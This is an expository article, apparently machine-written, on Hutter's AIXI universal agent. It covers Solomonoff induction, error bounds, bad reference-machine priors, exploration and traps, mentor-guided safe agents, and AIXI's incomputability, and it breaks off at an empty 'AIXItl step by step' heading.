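# AIXI-style universal agents and real-world planning: what capability would make it feasible

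## What a universal agent is and what useful planning means

A universal agent is designed to do well in every environment that a computer program could produce, without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI is a mathematical model that combines two older theories. It makes predictions using Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which initially gives every computable environment some probability and simpler ones more. It then uses sequential decision theory to consider every possible future up to some limit and choose the action with the best average outcome.

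No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers disagree about whether it is any guide to real-world planning. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, call it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence but concede that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not by itself show how to build a combustion engine. Whether a machine must come anywhere near AIXI to plan well is a separate question, and the answer depends on what "plan well" means.

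### The loop of actions and percepts

At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. Nonzero rewards may be rare. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) gives the example of a chess game in which the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

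The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. An environment is a rule, possibly random, that produces the next percept from the history and the latest action, and $\mu$ denotes the true environment. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, for every history.

This setting assumes very little. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) assumes finitely many possible actions and percepts, bounded rewards, a finite horizon (the number of future steps over which the agent evaluates a plan) and an environment that some program can compute. The last assumption is a conjecture about physics. Most researchers accept that a program could simulate any finite physical process, though Genewein and colleagues note that Roger Penrose has proposed otherwise.

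AIXI treats the entire history as the state, and no history occurs twice, so Hutter did not require situations to repeat. By his account, the reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time succeeded only where the number of states was small or where some method of generalising had made it small. He pictured an agent with a lifetime of at most about $2^{32}$ (four billion) steps and about $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and percept at each step. Such an agent will almost never meet the same situation again, so it has to rely on regularities.

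### Weighing every computable world

Regularities enter through the length of programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that makes a fixed reference machine $U$ print it:

$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\}$$

A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A string of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it. The complexity of an environment $\mu$, written $K(\mu)$, is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This constant is negligible for long strings but can matter a good deal for short ones.

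Solomonoff derived probabilities from program length. If a machine reads fair coin flips as its program, the chance that the flips spell out a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs are far more likely than long ones. Adding up these chances over all the programs that compute an environment $\mu$ gives it a starting weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, to within a constant factor. This assignment of weights is the universal prior. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight, but never with zero. Hutter credits the preference for short programs to Ockham, who favored the simplest explanation, and the nonzero weights to Epicurus, who would discard no explanation that fits the facts.

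Experience then moves the weights by Bayes' rule. Let $w(\nu)$ be the present weight of a candidate environment $\nu$, and let $\xi$ be the mixture, the weighted average of what all the candidates predict. After history $h$, action $a$ and percept $e$, the new weight is

$$w_{\text{new}}(\nu)=w(\nu)\cdot\frac{\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)}$$

A candidate gains weight if it assigned the percept a higher probability than the weighted average across all candidates. A deterministic candidate that failed to predict the percept drops to zero weight permanently. Solomonoff induction is prediction that starts from the universal prior and updates the weights in this way.

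Aslanides and Everitt (2018), in *AIXI Tutorial Part II*, demonstrate the update with a small example. Their robot knows the layout of a maze but not which tile holds a reward dispenser, so it starts by considering every possible tile equally likely. As it explores, it comes to consider some of the tiles less likely. When it finds the dispenser, it immediately becomes certain of that tile.

### Searching every future

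Suppose for a moment that the agent knows $\mu$. Choosing well is then a matter of calculation, and the procedure is expectimax: work back from the horizon, taking the best action wherever the agent chooses and the average over percepts wherever the environment responds. If $V_m(h)$ is the expected reward over the next $m$ steps after history $h$, then

$$V_m(h)=\max_a\sum_e \mu(e\mid h,a)\,\bigl[r+V_{m-1}(h,a,e)\bigr],\qquad V_0=0$$

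where $r$ is the reward inside percept $e$. The value of no remaining steps is zero, the value of one remaining step follows from that, and so on up to $m$. Hutter claimed no novelty for this part, which he called the essence of sequential decision theory in a new form.

The length of the horizon makes a large difference. In a series of chess games that reward only a win, almost every move brings no reward, and an agent with a horizon of one step has no reason to prefer any of those moves to another. Hutter adds that this agent would still play very badly with a finer reward, such as a count of the pieces. A horizon much longer than a typical game is enough to fix this.

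AIXI does the same calculation with the mixture $\xi$ in place of the unknown $\mu$. During the search, the agent follows branches containing percepts it has not yet received, and in each branch it predicts with the weights it would have by then. The plan therefore takes account of what the agent will learn on the way. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011), which describes a small working relative of AIXI, identifies this updating as the main subtlety of searching over histories.

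### The AIXI equation

Put together, the two halves fit on one line. At step $t$, with a horizon of $m$ steps that ends at step $n=t+m-1$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_n}\sum_{e_n}\,[\,r_t+\cdots+r_n\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_n)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_n}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It reads most easily from right to left.

- $q$ is a program, one candidate for the environment, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.
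- The condition under the last sum keeps only those programs that, given the agent's actions, output every percept received so far and then one particular imagined future. Learning happens here, by elimination.
- $r_t+\cdots+r_n$ is the total reward in that imagined future.
- Each $\sum_e$ averages over the percepts that could come next. A percept counts for more if short programs lead to it.
- Each $\max_a$ takes the best action at that point, with all earlier percepts of the branch already in hand.
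- $\arg\max$ returns the action itself and not its value. The agent carries it out, receives a real percept and does the whole calculation again.

The equation has no separate term for chance because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic programs. The weights don't have to add up to one, since dividing them all by the same number would not change which action scores highest. The equation doesn't specify the reference machine $U$ or the horizon $m$, so somebody has to choose both.

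Hutter offered AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour given unlimited computational resources, an assumption he states at the start of his 2003 introduction. In 2012 he still described it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", because it is incomputable. By then he had also constructed a computable version, AIXItl.

AIXI is optimal in a narrow sense. According to Genewein and colleagues, no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment. An agent built for one environment can earn more there than AIXI does. The same weighted average, computed for any agent, is that agent's Legg-Hutter intelligence.

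### Two levers

An example small enough to work by hand shows how all the parts work together. The agent has two levers. Lever L always pays 0.5. Lever R pays 1 on every pull in world G and 0 on every pull in world B. The full AIXI would also consider infinitely many other worlds, such as one in which R starts to pay on the hundredth pull, but this example needs only two. The program for G is 2 bits longer than the program for B, so G starts with a quarter of B's weight, or 1/5 for G and 4/5 for B.

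A single pull of R gives an average reward of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for L, so an agent with a horizon of one step pulls L. L gives 0.5 in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing from the pull and its weights don't change. It therefore keeps pulling L for as long as it runs.

Now let the horizon be $m$ steps and start with R. If R pays 1, world B is out, and the best continuation is R for the other $m-1$ steps, worth $m-1$. If R pays 0, world G is out, and the best continuation is L, worth $0.5(m-1)$. The average over the two outcomes is

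$$\tfrac15\,[1+(m-1)]+\tfrac45\,[0+0.5(m-1)]=0.6m-0.4$$

Pulling L throughout is worth $0.5m$. Trying R first is better when $0.1m$ exceeds 0.4, that is, when $m$ exceeds 4.

| Horizon $m$ | L throughout | R first, then adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 |

Each pull of L before the trial lowers the plan's value by 0.1, so an agent that has reason to try R at all should try it immediately.

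This sum includes no separate reward for curiosity. R is worth trying only because the agent can choose again afterwards. An agent that had to fix its whole sequence of pulls in advance would never choose R, since pulling R every time is worth $0.2m$, and pulling it once before switching to L loses 0.3 with no benefit. The gain from trying R comes from the second $\max$ in the equation, which follows the first percept. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the general point that the optimal Bayesian policy values an action for both its reward and its information, because information can lead to more reward later.

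Many learning algorithms add an explicit novelty bonus to get the same effect, but the bonus can lead to different behavior from AIXI's. Suppose the agent has a third lever that gives no reward and shows a new random pattern each time, with the same odds in both worlds. A novelty bonus could keep an agent at that lever indefinitely. AIXI assigns the lever a value of zero because no pattern would change any later choice. AIXI also stops exploring by itself once it is certain enough, which saves effort when the certainty is justified.

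How far this solves the exploration-exploitation problem depends on the horizon. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, also from 2000, Hutter claimed that most if not all such problems vanish with a sufficiently long horizon, a sufficiently general prior, or both. Aslanides and Everitt are more cautious. In a harder version of their maze, where the robot knows neither the layout nor the number of dispensers, it explores efficiently at first but then settles for a locally optimal policy, because its horizon is too short for further exploration to look worthwhile. The lever example suggests how long "sufficiently long" may have to be. If the program for G is $d$ bits longer than the program for B, the same calculation gives a threshold of $2^d$ steps, which is 4 steps for a two-bit difference and 1,024 for a ten-bit difference.

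### What counts as useful planning

In the lever example, "planning" can amount to following a short rule: try R once, then stay with whichever lever gave more reward. This rule earns exactly $0.6m-0.4$ without any search. When such a short rule does as well as a planner, running the planner wastes computation.

As a working standard, an agent plans usefully in the real world if it can choose actions that reach distant goals clearly better than simple habits do, and can do so in time and with a practical amount of experience. A habit is a rule that maps the present situation to an action without looking ahead. The standard specifies simple habits because the line between habit and planning is not sharp. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two by whether computation is reused. A pure planner searches through experience simulated by a model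 and has to start over after the next observation, while a learned policy stores the results of earlier computation in its parameters and reuses them. Programs such as MuZero do both, since they train a policy to predict the actions that search recommends. Such a policy contains a great deal of past planning, so its success should not count against planning, and the fair comparison is with habits that someone could write down in a few lines.

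The standard does not require optimal behaviour. Over 100 steps with the levers, a planner with an expected reward of 57, compared with AIXI's 59.6, would still do much better than an agent that always pulls L. So useful planning may be feasible even though nobody can compute AIXI. But the standard also includes two conditions, "in time" and "affordable", that are missing from the equation.

To plan usefully, an agent must predict, search and act in real time. Veness and colleagues identify the first two abilities in the AIXI equation, calling the mixture over programs "learning" and the expectimax search "planning". They say both must be approximated before the agent can run.

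The AIXI equation has no term for acting in real time. In Hutter's formal model, the agent and the environment are two machines that share tapes, and the environment's machine reads an action only after the agent's machine has written it, however long that takes. In traffic, conditions keep changing while the agent computes. Genewein and colleagues list real time among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence, since an experiment that nobody can simulate precisely enough takes as long as the physical process does.

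An agent can have two of these three abilities and still fail because it lacks the third. Suppose it predicts badly and gives world G a weight of 1/50 instead of the correct 1/5. Its threshold for trying R is then 49 steps, so with a horizon of 40 it will ignore R however thoroughly it searches. If its weights are right but it searches only three steps ahead, it will pull L every time and collect 50 over a life of 100 steps, where AIXI would expect 59.6. If its weights are right and its search is full, but it finishes after someone has taken the levers away, it will collect nothing.

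## How much experience the ideal agent needs

Prediction, the first of these three abilities, has the most developed theory. Even with unlimited computing, an agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction makes errors until it has learned what kind of world it is in. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total of these errors is finite and depends on how complex the world is, not on how long the agent lives.

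### Solomonoff's error bound

The bound applies to a predictor that only watches. A computable environment $\mu$ produces symbols $x_1,x_2,\ldots$, and before each one the predictor assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. Its error at that step is the squared difference between its probabilities and the true ones, added up over the possible symbols. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the result for the expected total over an infinite sequence:

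$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Bigl[\sum_{x_t}\bigl(\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr]\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2+O(1)$$

The $O(1)$ is a constant that depends on the reference machine. Error is measured against $\mu$'s probabilities rather than the actual outcomes. If $\mu$ is a fair coin, a predictor that gives heads a probability of 1/2 has zero error, although about half its guesses would be wrong.

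The proof is short and rests on the fact that $\mu$ is itself one of the candidates in the mixture.

1. The mixture's probability for a sequence $x$ is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$. So $\xi(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every $x$. This property is called dominance.
2. Taking logarithms gives $\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}\le K(\mu)\ln 2$, however long $x$ is.
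3. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term per step. The expected value of each term is the relative entropy, which measures how much worse $\xi$ predicts that step than $\mu$ does. It is never negative.
4. The squared error at a step is never larger than the relative entropy at that step. The squared errors therefore also add up to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

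The constant comes in because the weight of $\mu$ is $2^{-K(\mu)}$ only to within a constant factor.

For a deterministic sequence of bits, a simpler argument bounds the number of wrong guesses. If the predictor always guesses the bit with more weight, each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program always keeps its weight of $2^{-K}$, so there can be at most about $K$ wrong guesses. With noise, even a predictor that knows $\mu$ sometimes guesses wrong. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives a bound on how many more wrong guesses Solomonoff's predictor makes than one that knows $\mu$.

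If the shortest program for an environment has a million bits (125 kilobytes), the bound on the total squared error is about 693,000. Over a billion steps, the squared error therefore averages less than 0.0007 per step.

The whole sequence has to come from a computable $\mu$, and the error bound is much weaker without this assumption. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider sequences that are only partly predictable, such as 00 11 00 00 11, where every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits may follow no computable rule. The error on the repeated bits still tends to zero, but the bound on their total squared error grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern, so each further bit of program multiplies the bound instead of adding 0.69 to it.

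### What the agent already knows

The agent may be able to learn much of a million-bit description beforehand. Let $z$ be background data and $K(\mu\mid z)$ the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$ given $z$. If $K(\mu\mid z)$ is only 1,000 bits, the bound falls from about 693,000 to about 693.

A robot starting work in an unfamiliar house would need to learn only the floor plan and the family's habits. Falling cups, doors and human speech work much the same in every house, so records from other houses cover them. At one unit of error per minute, the robot would take 481 days to make 693,000 units of error and less than twelve hours to make 693.

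*Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* proves a version of this for a predictor that has already seen data $x$. For everything that comes afterwards, $K(\mu)$ in the bound gives way to

$$K(\mu\mid x)+K(\ell(x))$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the length of $x$. The second term is the price of marking where the background data ends, and it is small. Specifying the length of a trillion-bit record takes about 50 bits, which adds 35 to the 693.

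The predictor may well still accumulate the other 692,000 units of error while it works through the background data, but wrong predictions about recorded events do no damage. A robot without that data would accumulate them in the house, where mistakes can cause damage. The data also has to be relevant. A trillion recorded coin flips would leave $K(\mu\mid z)$ at about a million bits.

### A total without a timetable

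Solomonoff's bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur. In a deterministic world that takes a million bits to describe, it allows a wrong guess at every one of the first million steps, so it guarantees nothing for an agent that lives for fewer steps than that.

Errors can also come very late. A simple environment might switch to another simple rule at step one billion. Encoding the number one billion takes only about 40 bits of program, so the bound for this environment is hardly higher than for one that never switches. The two environments are identical until the switch, so a predictor that has been right almost a billion times can then be wrong. For a million-bit environment, the bound implies that the expected squared error can exceed 0.01 on at most 69 million steps, but those steps could come at any time.

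A planner also has to predict further ahead than the next step, which raises the total. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, prove a bound for events that never happen in the true environment. Suppose that after every step the agent computes the probability that such an event will happen exactly $s$ steps later. Over the agent's whole life, these probabilities add up to at most $s\ln(1/w_\mu)$ in expectation, where $w_\mu$ is the starting weight of the true environment. For a million-bit environment and $s=100$, the bound is 69 million, compared with 693,000 for $s=1$. For claims about the entire future, such as "this will never happen", they cite an earlier result by Cohen and Hutter that confidence can grow more slowly than any computable function.

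### Good predictions and bad actions

The discussion so far has assumed an agent that only observes. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) distinguishes passive problems, such as deciding whether to take an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather, from active ones, such as treating a patient, who may die from the wrong treatment. Hutter concedes that the convergence results for active agents are much weaker.

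The weakness is that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy but need not learn what rewards other actions would have brought. In the two-lever example, an agent that pulls L forever predicts a reward of 0.5 each time and is always right. It satisfies Solomonoff's bound but never finds out whether R gives a reward of 1.

Asymptotic optimality is a stronger requirement. In every environment of a given class, the expected future reward of the agent's policy must approach the best achievable from the same history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports Laurent Orseau's proof that a Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI does not meet this requirement for the class of all computable environments. AIXI may stop exploring too early and never discover its mistake.

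### A reference machine that dictates the policy

How early AIXI stops exploring depends on its prior, which depends on the reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unfortunate choice of machine can prevent AIXI from exploring at all. Leike and Hutter scale rewards so that the value of any policy lies between 0 and 1, and they use discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, instead of a fixed horizon.

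1. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, and a small number $\varepsilon$, for example 0.01.
2. Define an environment $\nu$ that contains a threat. While the agent acts as $\pi$ would, $\nu$ produces percepts with exactly the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture $\xi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it pays 0 forever.
3. Form a new mixture, $\xi'=\frac12\nu+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so $\xi'$ is a legitimate universal mixture, and there is a reference machine that produces it.
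4. Let the agent follow $\pi$ for a while. Since $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability, Bayes' rule never changes the balance between them. Scaled to add up to one, their weights are $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ and $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$, or about 0.99 and 0.0099, after one step or after a trillion.
5. Compare the agent's options. A departure from $\pi$ earns 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its value is at most 0.0099. If $\pi$ has a value above 0.01, the agent will stay with $\pi$.

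Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With the two levers, let $\pi$ be the policy of always pulling L, which has a value of 0.5. Trying R has a value of at most 0.0099, even if R would in fact give a reward of 1 every time. The agent therefore always pulls L and never gets evidence against the threat.

This changes the reference machine very little. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, programs for the ordinary machine need only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, which raises Solomonoff's bound by less than 5. The choice between the two machines hardly matters for a passive predictor, but it determines every action AIXI takes.

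Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior will do the same, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. An agent with a horizon of one step avoids the problem because threats to later rewards don't affect it. Ergodic Markov decision processes (roughly, environments with recurring states in which no mistake is permanent) are another exception, provided that the agent looks further and further ahead over time.

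A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions. The machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key and uses them to scramble the agent's actions before the rest of the program receives them. Averaged over all keys, every action gives the same probabilities of percepts. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to dismiss than the first, because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime exceeds $m$ steps.

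### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal for any reference machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal.

If another policy does better than $\pi$ in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. We can then construct an environment that replays this history and gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ there, so it does not match or beat $\pi$ in every environment. The constructed environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, since it stores only one history and one action. The argument applies to any $\pi$, so an agent that does nothing is Pareto optimal,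 just as AIXI is.

AIXI keeps its highest score on Legg-Hutter intelligence, but this score depends on the reference machine too.

### Looking for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. An obvious remedy would be to use a natural machine, but nobody has managed to define one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist. One could also require short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but somebody would have to choose that machine, and the rule might not even exclude dogmatic machines. For a dogmatic machine, the translation program needs only seven bits in one direction. In the other, it mainly needs enough bits to describe the standard machine and the policy $\pi$, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description.

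Still, the result describes a worst case. Leike and Hutter assigned half of the total weight to the environment with the threat. If its weight were one in a million, the threat would change the agent's choice only between options whose values differ by about a millionth or less. The theorem shows that the definition of AIXI allows a disastrous prior, but not that an ordinary programming language would produce one.

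### Exploration by Thompson sampling

The dogmatic prior works because AIXI never acts on a possibility that it considers unlikely and expects to lose reward by testing. Thompson sampling does act on such possibilities. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment until only a small fraction of the discounted reward remains, and then draws again.

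In the lever example with the dogmatic prior, world G has a weight of about 0.0099 × 1/5, so the agent draws it about once in 500 tries. When it draws G, it pulls R. The first nonzero reward after that contradicts the threat, whose weight drops to zero permanently.

Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected gap between its value and the best possible value tends to zero. They assume that the true environment belongs to a countable class and has a positive starting weight. The reference machine therefore no longer determines the agent's long-run performance, but it still affects how long the agent takes to get close to optimal. For example, if $\varepsilon$ were one in a million, G would come up about once in five million draws. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think a concrete rate is likely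 impossible for classes this large. Over any fixed lifetime, the agent's performance still depends on the reference machine.

Exploration of this kind can also be wasteful. Consider 1,001 levers, of which the first always pays 0.999. One of the others pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which. A Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first lever and loses 1 over 1,000 pulls. Thompson sampling loses about 500, because it picks one of the others, acts as if it were the good one, usually gets nothing and picks again.

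### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A trap, a situation with low rewards from which the agent can never escape, does far more harm than a wasted pull. Suppose there are two doors. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are reversed. An agent that always goes left gets nothing in the second world, and one that tosses a coin loses half of the possible reward on average in either world. The agent learns which world it is in only after choosing a door, when it can no longer change its reward.

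For this reason no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in all computable environments. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment, and it is sublinear if the average loss per step tends to zero. Leike and colleagues prove sublinear regret for Thompson sampling, but they have to assume a well-behaved discount function and a recoverable environment. An environment is recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible for a time and then switches to the best policy can regain almost all of the value, at least late in its life. Many games and office tasks are close to recoverable, but surgery is not.

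Without that assumption, asymptotic optimality can even be a bad sign. Once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally good, so it counts as optimal. Ebtekar and Cohen also cite a 2021 proof by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter that an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. An agent that explores enough to correct every error in its prior will eventually fall into every trap it can reach, but exploring less leaves some errors uncorrected.

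### Guidance by a mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen avoid this dilemma with an agent they call Golden Handcuffs, which leaves exploration to one or more mentors who already know which actions are safe. The mentors may be human operators or trusted AI policies. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, for some large $L$. After long experience of good rewards, the agent therefore has much more to lose than to gain from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's estimate of future reward falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times, and the agent learns from what they do.

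This solves the lever problem if a mentor is willing to pull R, since the agent then sees what happens. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, in the long run, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all time steps. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the true environment's starting weight, so a reference machine that needs seven more bits to describe that environment makes little difference. But the bound compares the agent with its best mentor rather than with the best possible policy.

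In the proof, a mentor's random turn begins with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$ and lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, these turns take up about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion. Even with a single mentor, $L=1$ and an environment of only 1,000 bits, the bound on the average squared shortfall takes more than $10^{19}$ steps to drop below 0.01. A real agent might learn much faster than this worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

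Safety places a further requirement on $L$. Suppose a program of $K(E)$ bits can recognize a catastrophe $E$. If $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $C$ is a constant of the reference machine, the agent will never cause $E$ unless a mentor has already done so. For a 100-bit program, $L$ must exceed $10^{30}$ even if $C$ is zero, and the bound on the shortfall grows with the square of $L$. The reference machine therefore matters much more for safety than for performance, because each additional bit in $C$ doubles the required $L$.

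Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is not computable and that it cannot tell good novelty from bad. It may be unable to achieve results beyond its mentors' abilities. The method also assumes that a mentor always knows a safe action, even in situations the agent has created.

### Real data before the first action

Records of what others have done can give the agent some of the same experience at less risk. The agent keeps believing the threat in the dogmatic prior only because it never sees anyone depart from $\pi$. If its history begins with a record of somebody pulling R and later receiving any reward, the threat is refuted before the agent makes its first choice. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to the early steps, when an agent knows little and relies heavily on its prior. A long record lets the agent get through this period without acting.

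For an agent to learn what it needs from recorded experience, the record must show actions and their consequences, including actions the agent would not have chosen itself. A film of a busy street shows what tends to happen there, but not what would happen if the robot stepped off the curb. The agent must also have grounds to treat the recorded actions as equivalent to its own. Finally, the record must contain the traps, or enough information to infer them, so that the agent does not have to discover them by falling into them.

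Even a very long record doesn't completely remove the agent's dependence on the reference machine. One can change the environment $\nu$ so that its threat begins only when the record ends. For a record of a trillion steps, this takes about 50 more bits of program, and nothing in the record can contradict the changed environment. On an ordinary machine, this environment has little weight, and so do countless others that instead punish the agent for following $\pi$. But if somebody builds the machine to give it half the weight, all five steps of Leike and Hutter's construction still work. A long record therefore protects an agent whose prior is bad by accident, but not one whose prior was designed to be bad after the record ends.

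## What the ideal agent costs to compute

The error bounds measure how much experience an agent needs but not how much computation, and the two can differ enormously. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher that anyone can break by finding the two prime factors of a public number. The rule for decrypting is short, so AIXI would need very little experience to learn it. But applying the rule means factoring the public number, which no practical amount of computing can do. Hutter could state his theory so simply because he separated these two requirements, but a real planner has to meet both.

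### Degrees of incomputability

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program, whether it will ever stop. One example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. A second program can still approach the answer by running the first, answering "no" while it runs and changing to "yes" if it stops. This answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is still "no", nobody can tell whether it is final. A quantity is limit computable if a program can approach it in this way, by revising its answer without ever indicating which revision is the last.

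Some questions are harder than that. Suppose a program prints a star each time it finds another pair of primes that differ by two, and we want to know whether it will print stars forever. After a long gap, another star may or may not come, so a procedure that revises its answer could switch between "yes" and "no" indefinitely. No such procedure settles on the right answer for every program. A machine could do so only with an oracle that answers halting questions. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how many levels of such oracles they need.

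In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out where AIXI belongs in this hierarchy. They require any ideal agent to be limit computable, because a model that no computer can even approach would be useless as a guide to practical research. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the predictions of Solomonoff induction meet this requirement, although a variant that ignores all programs with finite output does not.

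### Ties and worlds that end

AIXI must also choose an action, and ties make this difficult. If levers L and R have exactly the same value, an agent that only approximates the two values may rank L ahead, then R, then L again, without end, because it cannot rule out that one lever is better by a tiny amount. An agent that accepts a loss of up to $\varepsilon$ can avoid this by keeping its present choice until the estimate for another action is ahead by a fixed margin. Since the estimates converge, the choice eventually settles.

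Worlds that end cause a different problem, because some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in futures that continue forever, which raises questions like the one about the stars. It also leads to strange choices. Leike and Hutter describe a world where one action gives a reward of 1 and then everything ends, while the other gives a reward of almost nothing and the world continues without further rewards. Under the original definition, the agent prefers the second action. Leike and Hutter therefore use a recursive definition that counts every reward the agent receives.

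With this recursive definition, or with a finite lifetime, a version of AIXI within $\varepsilon$ of optimal is limit computable on every reference machine. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate. The proof that AIXI is not limit computable covers only the original definition with an infinite horizon, and only for specially constructed reference machines, though the paper's abstract omits these restrictions.

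In 2003, Hutter described AIXI as "only asymptotically computable". This is correct for the near-optimal versions just mentioned, unproved for the exact agent with a finite lifetime, and false for some agents with an infinite horizon.

If the agent knows its environment and that environment never ends, a near-optimal policy is computable, though the search may take very long. The incomputability of near-optimal AIXI therefore comes from learning over all programs, not from planning ahead. Better exploration does not have to make the agent less computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that explores deliberately, is still limit computable, and whose average gap to the best possible value shrinks to zero over time.

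But limit computability helps little in practice. On some reference machines, an agent that is always within 1/9 of the best value (on a scale from 0 to 1) would have to answer halting questions correctly, so nobody can calculate in advance how long to wait for its final answer.

### Why no AIXI is computable

Leike and Hutter also prove that no program can act exactly as AIXI does, whatever the reference machine. The argument is short.

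1. Suppose a program $\pi$ always chose AIXI's action.
2. Construct a world $\mu$ that runs a copy of $\pi$. It pays 0 as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would, and 1 at every step after the first departure. Since $\pi$ is computable, so is $\mu$.
3. Put AIXI in this world. By assumption it acts as $\pi$ does, so it receives 0 at every step. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, and the value it expects from continuing falls toward 0.
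4. $\mu$ has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least its starting weight $w_\mu$. A departure would earn the maximum in $\mu$, so its value is at least $w_\mu$.
5. At some point, continuing is worth less than $w_\mu$ and AIXI must depart. But $\pi$ never departs from itself, which contradicts the assumption.

The dogmatic prior could keep the agent on its policy only because that policy yielded enough reward. Here the policy yields none, so even the smallest chance of a higher reward makes AIXI abandon it.

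Every real agent therefore differs from AIXI in some computable world. But the world in the proof has to run the agent's entire program and reward any action other than the one the program outputs. The theorem is no reason to think houses, roads or laboratories behave like this.

### AIXItl step by step

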